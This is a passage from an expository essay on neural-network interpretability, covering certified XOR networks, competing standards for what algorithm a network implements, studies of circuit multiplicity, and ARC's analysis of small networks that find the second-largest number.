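ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)).

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the network and the formula agree on every row, and they claim nothing about inputs that are not bits. The function |x₁ − x₂| also computes XOR on bits, but at (0.5, 0.5) it equals 0, while this XOR network outputs 1.

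Agreement between the network and the formula does not make the formula correct. A separate theorem limits the share of rows on which it is wrong to at most

C √( m (2ˢ + S ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T ),

where B is the number of bits, T the number of training examples, m the maximum number of rounds, S the number of bits that matter and C an unspecified constant. The parameter δ is part of the allowed probability of failure. Even if C were 1, a limit of 10% with B = 20, S = 6, m = 20 and δ = 0.05 would require about 166,000 examples.

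The theorem assumes exact labels and, in its main form, rows drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that influence estimates are accurate, that influential bits stand out clearly from the others, and that each round uses fresh data, which the practical version of the method does not use. The most restrictive assumption is that the remaining error in every round depends on at most S bits, with S no larger than K. In the first round the remaining error is the whole rule, so the theorem covers only rules that depend on at most K bits.

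The experiments used random rules, and most of these depended on more than K bits. Five of the eleven set-ups show the range of results, with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and width for comparison:

| Bits | Bits that matter | Limit K | Training rows | Accuracy, certified network | Accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
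| 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | 100% |

Where the limit matched the rule, the method nearly reproduced the full truth table from about 3% of its rows. The limit was too low in the other ten set-ups. Ordinary training did better in seven of them, although it provides no formula to inspect. The certified network did better in the remaining three, including the one with 500 training rows, but neither method reached 80% accuracy there. In one set-up, the certified network was trained on the correct labels for all 1,048,576 rows and still got about 8% of them wrong. Its certificate is still valid because the network and the formula give the same wrong answers.

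## Do the weights settle which algorithm the network runs?

If we know a network's weights, we can calculate every number it produces on the way to an output. We can then rule out many accounts of how it works, but often not all of them.

### Two networks for XOR

The network

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

computes XOR by counting the ones and correcting the result when there are two. The network

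ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

is the member of the XOR family that computes |x₁ − x₂|. The table shows the values of the two hidden neurons in each, followed by the output.

| Input | Counting: hidden values | Counting: output | Difference: hidden values | Difference: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
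| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The counting network and the difference network give the same outputs on all four two-bit inputs, but their hidden values differ. The counting network has the same hidden values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), since each contains a single one. The difference network has different hidden values for those two inputs but the same hidden values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its hidden values therefore don't determine the number of ones, so it cannot be counting them.

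The last two rows show that these networks also compute different functions, so we could tell them apart by querying them with inputs that are not bits. Querying can't distinguish the flipped pair from an earlier section, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x), because they agree at every input. We can tell only from the weights that the first starts from 0 and adds, while the second starts from 1 and subtracts.

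### One set of weights, several descriptions

Now take the difference network alone. Four examples force its weights, up to trivial symmetries, if the architecture has two hidden neurons and no biases. We can still describe what it does in at least three ways:

- subtract one number from the other and drop the sign,
- find the larger number and subtract the smaller,
- work out by how much each number exceeds the other, counting a shortfall as zero, and add the two results.

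The second description follows from the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, which ARC uses to interpret neurons in its networks. The first neuron therefore outputs the larger number minus x₂, and the second outputs the larger number minus x₁. Their sum is twice the larger number minus (x₁ + x₂), which equals the larger number minus the smaller. For the input (5, 2), this is 10 − 7 = 3.

All three descriptions give the right output for every input, but they don't fit the hidden layer equally well. The inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1) produce the same hidden values, 1 and 0, although the larger number is 1 in one case and 2 in the other. The hidden layer therefore doesn't record the larger number, so the network does not first find that number and then subtract the other. The hidden layer does record the signed difference, which equals the first hidden value minus the second.

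We can choose between the two remaining descriptions by changing the hidden values while the network runs. At (3, 1) the hidden values are 2 and 0, and at (0, 5) they are 0 and 5. If we run the network on (3, 1) but replace both hidden values with those from (0, 5), it outputs 5, as both descriptions predict. If we replace only the second value, the hidden values become 2 and 5 and the network outputs 7. The third description predicts 7 because it adds the two amounts. The first predicts 3, because the signed difference would be 2 − 5 = −3.

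One could object that this last test is unfair because no real input turns both neurons on, so the hidden values 2 and 5 never occur in normal operation. Whether a description of the algorithm has to cover such states depends on what we want from the description, not on the weights.

### Three standards for running an algorithm

Morrison's *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024) sets out three positions on what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. His example is the function 2x + 2, which a network might compute by doubling its input and then adding two, or by adding one and then doubling, which he writes as 2(x + 1).

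The standard view in interpretability and the philosophy of computation is that a network runs an algorithm only if parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's intermediate results. A network runs 2(x + 1) only if something inside it corresponds to x + 1, and runs 2x + 2 only if something corresponds to 2x. We relied on this view when we looked for the larger number in the hidden layer. Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts for only a few tasks in a few networks, perhaps because most networks don't have them.

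On another view, two networks run the same algorithm if they give the same output for every input, including new inputs. This standard can separate the two XOR networks, but not 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), which are equal for every x. Examples that determine the function would then also determine the algorithm, but only because "algorithm" would mean little more than "function".

Morrison proposes that the algorithm a network implements is the one that best predicts which related tasks it learns quickly. A network that computes 2x + 2 by doubling first needs one adjustment to compute 4x + 2, because only the multiplier has to change. A network that adds first needs two, because 4x + 2 is 4(x + ½) and both numbers have to change. For 4x + 4, the reverse is true. A network that had memorised a list of answers would have to change every one of them, so it would learn neither task faster than the other.

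Some philosophers and scientists reject all three and argue that networks do not run algorithms at all. On one version of this view, describing a network as running an algorithm helps predict its behaviour but misdescribes what causes it.

### Counting the descriptions that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many descriptions meet the matching-parts standard in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and searched it in two ways.

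One search found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly after everything else is deleted. For each circuit, the researchers then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' values. The average circuit allowed 535.8 such assignments, for a total of about 45,500.

In the other search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. They applied the same test as above, copying the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed, and the two together fitted the network in 159 different ways.

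The difference network shows one source of this multiplicity. For bits, its first neuron is 1 only at (1, 0), so it computes "x₁ and not x₂", and the second computes "x₂ and not x₁". The output is 1 when either neuron is 1. We could call this last step either OR or XOR, because the two gates differ only when both of their inputs are 1, and these neurons are never both 1.

The reading also depends on the cutoff above which a neuron's value counts as 1. In the counting network, the first neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it computes OR with a cutoff of 0.5 and AND with a cutoff of 1.5. The AND reading fails here because the other neuron also computes AND, and XOR can't be worked out from AND alone. In larger networks, more than one cutoff can work. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, which differ only in their cutoffs and in how their gates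 treat combinations that never occur. One neuron in that circuit computes "not both" with a cutoff of 0.777, which separates (1, 1) from the other inputs, and XOR with a cutoff of 0.987, which separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the rest.

This suggests that the large totals exaggerate how much the descriptions disagree. The other search of the same network also suggests this. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on it, and 52 failed. Two of the four that passed are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". These are the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps, and they match the same neurons. The other two are also equivalent in this way and only add a redundant step. The search therefore leaves essentially one algorithm, with or without the redundant step, in several possible locations.

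When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one fitted algorithm. Neither training to a lower error nor choosing the simplest circuit singled out one explanation.

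Proving that the weights are unique would not rule out any of these descriptions, since they all describe the same weights. But the conditions that make weights unique can indirectly reduce the number of descriptions, because they leave no spare neurons. Deleting any neuron or connection from the difference network makes it get at least one row of the XOR table wrong, so it contains only one circuit, though the two readings of its last step remain. This fits the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, in which training a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. They had expected this because a network that computes more functions has less room for duplicates.

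### Does it matter, and does it happen in larger models?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. If we only want to predict or control a network, any description that lets us do so is enough. There is a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions.

For those who do want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a description to account for every state of the network. This would settle the choice between OR and XOR in the difference network. If we set both neurons to 1 by hand, the output is 2, well above any sensible cutoff, which matches OR but not XOR. This test has the drawback we met earlier, because its result depends on a state the network never enters on its own. Researchers already disagree about such interventions, which may activate normally dormant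 pathways.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but researchers can search part of one for alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined the same issue in small language models from three families. The test questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, recorded their values while the model answered only the first step, and copied those values into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example.

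Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin between the two answers was small, and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory because the dividing line between small and larger margins was chosen after seeing some of the results. The test for separate subsets compared only the model's scores for the two answers, without generating text.

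Another of Yavuz's experiments gives a reason for caution about the matching-parts standard itself. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons' values hardly varied from question to question, and replacing them with values from questions about other countries made almost no difference. The model depended on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it contained anything about the particular question. The 27% reduction therefore does not by itself show that the neurons store facts about capitals.

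*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the premise of Méloux and colleagues that explanations need not be unique, but reports that its own rival circuits are not functionally interchangeable. When circuits differ in this way, further tests could in principle favour one over another. The 85 circuits for XOR are harder to tell apart using only bits as inputs, because they agree on every row of the truth table, although they too might differ on other inputs.

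### Learning speed as evidence

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) tested the third standard in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*. They created 100 ReLU networks with one input, hidden layers of eight, four and eight neurons, and one output. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Each learned 2x + 2 for inputs between −50 and 50, and the researchers restarted any that failed.

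They then trained each network further on six pairs of new tasks. One pair was 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, another was 8x + 2 and 8x + 8, and the rest followed the same pattern with multipliers up to 20. In each pair, a network that doubles first should learn the first task faster, and a network that adds first should learn the second faster. They counted a network as faster on one task if its error on that task was lower than on the other for more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data, excluding batches after both errors had levelled off. They classified a network only if at least five of the six pairs agreed.

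Of the 100 networks, 13 were classified as 2·x + 2, 54 as 2·(x + 1), and 33 as neither. If each pair were an independent coin toss, about 22 networks in 100 would be classified by chance, and the probability of 67 or more being classified would be below 10⁻¹³.

Other methods barely detected the two classes. Accuracy did not predict a network's class, either on the original inputs or on inputs up to 600. The similarity of two networks' hidden values did not differ significantly between same-class and different-class pairs, and the similarity of their weights differed only slightly. Simple linear formulas recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer. Morrison and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, since both are linear functions of the input and the output. It is unavoidable in the last hidden layer, because the output, 2x + 2, is a linear function of that layer,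 and halving it gives x + 1 while subtracting 2 gives 2x. Recovering an intermediate value from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

They repeated the experiment with image classifiers to see whether a network detects two shapes with one joint detector or with separate ones. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, they attributed joint detectors to 29 and separate detectors to 24. With three-dimensional shapes, they attributed joint detectors to 20 and separate detectors to 36.

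### How far can we trust the learning test?

The coin-toss calculation makes the result look stronger than it is, because all six pairs test whether the constant term is easy to increase along with the slope. A network that favours one side in the first pair, for whatever reason, will probably favour it in the others. So the agreement shows that the networks differ consistently, but not that they run different algorithms.

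The two tasks in a pair are also very similar for these inputs. If the inputs are evenly spread from −50 to 50, a network that computes 2x + 2 starts with a mean squared error of about 3,333 on 4x + 2 and 3,337 on 4x + 4. The method records how often one error is lower, not by how much, so a small advantage can decide the class.

The failure to find the classes in the weights is not strong evidence either. Each network has 101 parameters, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on 80 networks at a time. With more parameters than networks, such a classifier can fit almost any labels without learning a pattern that holds for other networks. Its best accuracy on the remaining 20 networks, over 100 splits, was 65%. Always guessing the larger class would be right for 54% of all the networks. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that more networks might improve its accuracy.

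A more basic difficulty is that learning speed depends on the learning rule. Morrison and colleagues demonstrate this with a hand-built network that has two weights, both equal to 2, one on the input x and the other on a constant 1, so it computes 2x + 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, it learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, because only one weight has to change. When they add a penalty on the difference between the two weights, it learns 4x + 4 faster, because the weights can rise together. The network and its outputs are the same in both cases, but judged by which function it learns faster, it runs 2·x + 2 under the first rule and 2·(x + 1) under the second.

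Even with the learning rule fixed, rescaling a neuron can change the verdict. Consider f(x) = a ReLU(wx + b) and these two settings:

| | a | w | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second setting | 0.1 | 20 | 20 |

Both networks compute 2 ReLU(x + 1), which equals 2x + 2 for every x ≥ −1. They differ only in that we have moved a factor of 100 from the outgoing weight to the incoming weight and bias. Suppose we train each network on new labels at x = 1 and x = 3, using gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors with a step size of 1/8000.

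In the second setting, the neuron outputs 40 and 80, so a small change in a has a large effect, and training mostly changes a. Doubling a turns 2x + 2 into 4x + 4, and a single training step does this almost exactly. When the target is 4x + 2, the first step raises a to 0.17, and the network outputs 6.8 and 13.6 instead of 6 and 14. Removing most of the remaining error takes hundreds of thousands of steps. In the first setting, training mostly changes w and b, and the error for 4x + 2 stays below the error for 4x + 4 throughout.

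On this pair of tasks, the learning standard therefore assigns 2·x + 2 to the first setting and 2·(x + 1) to the second, although the two settings differ only by a trivial symmetry. Examples can at best determine a network's weights up to such symmetries, so under this standard even a complete proof of uniqueness would not settle which algorithm the network runs.

Morrison accepts that the algorithm depends on the learning rule and the training data, and argues that this is less objectionable than it may seem. Morrison and colleagues pose a dilemma. If matching parts are the best guide to which algorithm a network runs, we have no reason yet to think the learning test is reliable. If the learning test defines which algorithm a network runs, a network can run an algorithm without having any parts that correspond to its steps. The test does measure which changes a network learns easily. But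 the rescaling example counts against using it to explain how a finished network turns a given input into an output, because both settings carry out the same steps in different units.

### Known weights without an explanation

ARC judges a description by what it lets us work out, without asking which description is the true one. Its test is whether we can derive a network's accuracy from its structure. A crude explanation gives a poor estimate. For example, knowing only that a network chooses among ten positions suggests an accuracy of 10%.

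ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The first is whether the estimate is as accurate as one obtained by testing the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes reorganising its research in 2025 around beating random sampling. The second, which ARC calls surprise accounting, measures in bits the facts about the weights that the explanation had to check, plus whatever it leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights.

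The best-studied networks in *AlgZoo* read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second largest. They are recurrent, meaning the same hidden neurons update their values after each number, using the same weights every time. The smallest reads two numbers, has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters, and is wrong on about one list in 13,000.

ARC's analysis of this network led to a hand-built version that is always right. After reading x₀ and x₁, its two hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the same values as in the difference network. Its output layer subtracts one from the other instead of adding them, and the result shows which number is smaller.

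The trained network only approximates this. To explain its accuracy, ARC divided the plane of inputs into the regions where the network is linear and checked each one. In two of the regions, the network should weight the two numbers equally, but it does so only to within about 1 part in 2,000. ARC calculated the error rate from this mismatch and got very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection that training supplied.

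Checking every region becomes impractical for longer lists because the number of regions can grow exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding than it is for the smallest network.

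The 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers, is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its parts are clear. In one pair of neurons, the first holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and the second holds how much the latest exceeds it. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2), and the two values always add up to the largest number so far. Other neurons hold the largest number with one position left out, minus the latest number.

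This suggested a complete algorithm, which finds both the largest number and the runner-up by comparing the maximum of the whole list with the maximum when each position in turn is left out. ARC built a network that works this way and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden neurons. The trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built network. ARC's analysis of the clear parts covers only five neurons, and most of the other eleven have denser connections. The approximations also introduce errors that ARC has not yet accounted for, and these matter more in the more complicated neurons.

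After ARC published the networks, readers tried to explain how they work in a discussion that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One reader found that the values of four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron sharply reduces accuracy, and that the network seems to represent its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

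In a reply, the second reader was asked whether this account could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's behaviour. The reader then worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large number arrives. Once that sequence is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear map, which standard methods can analyse. The uniqueness proofs used the same technique. Here it produced a more detailed description of the network, but not yet the accuracy estimate that ARC had asked for.
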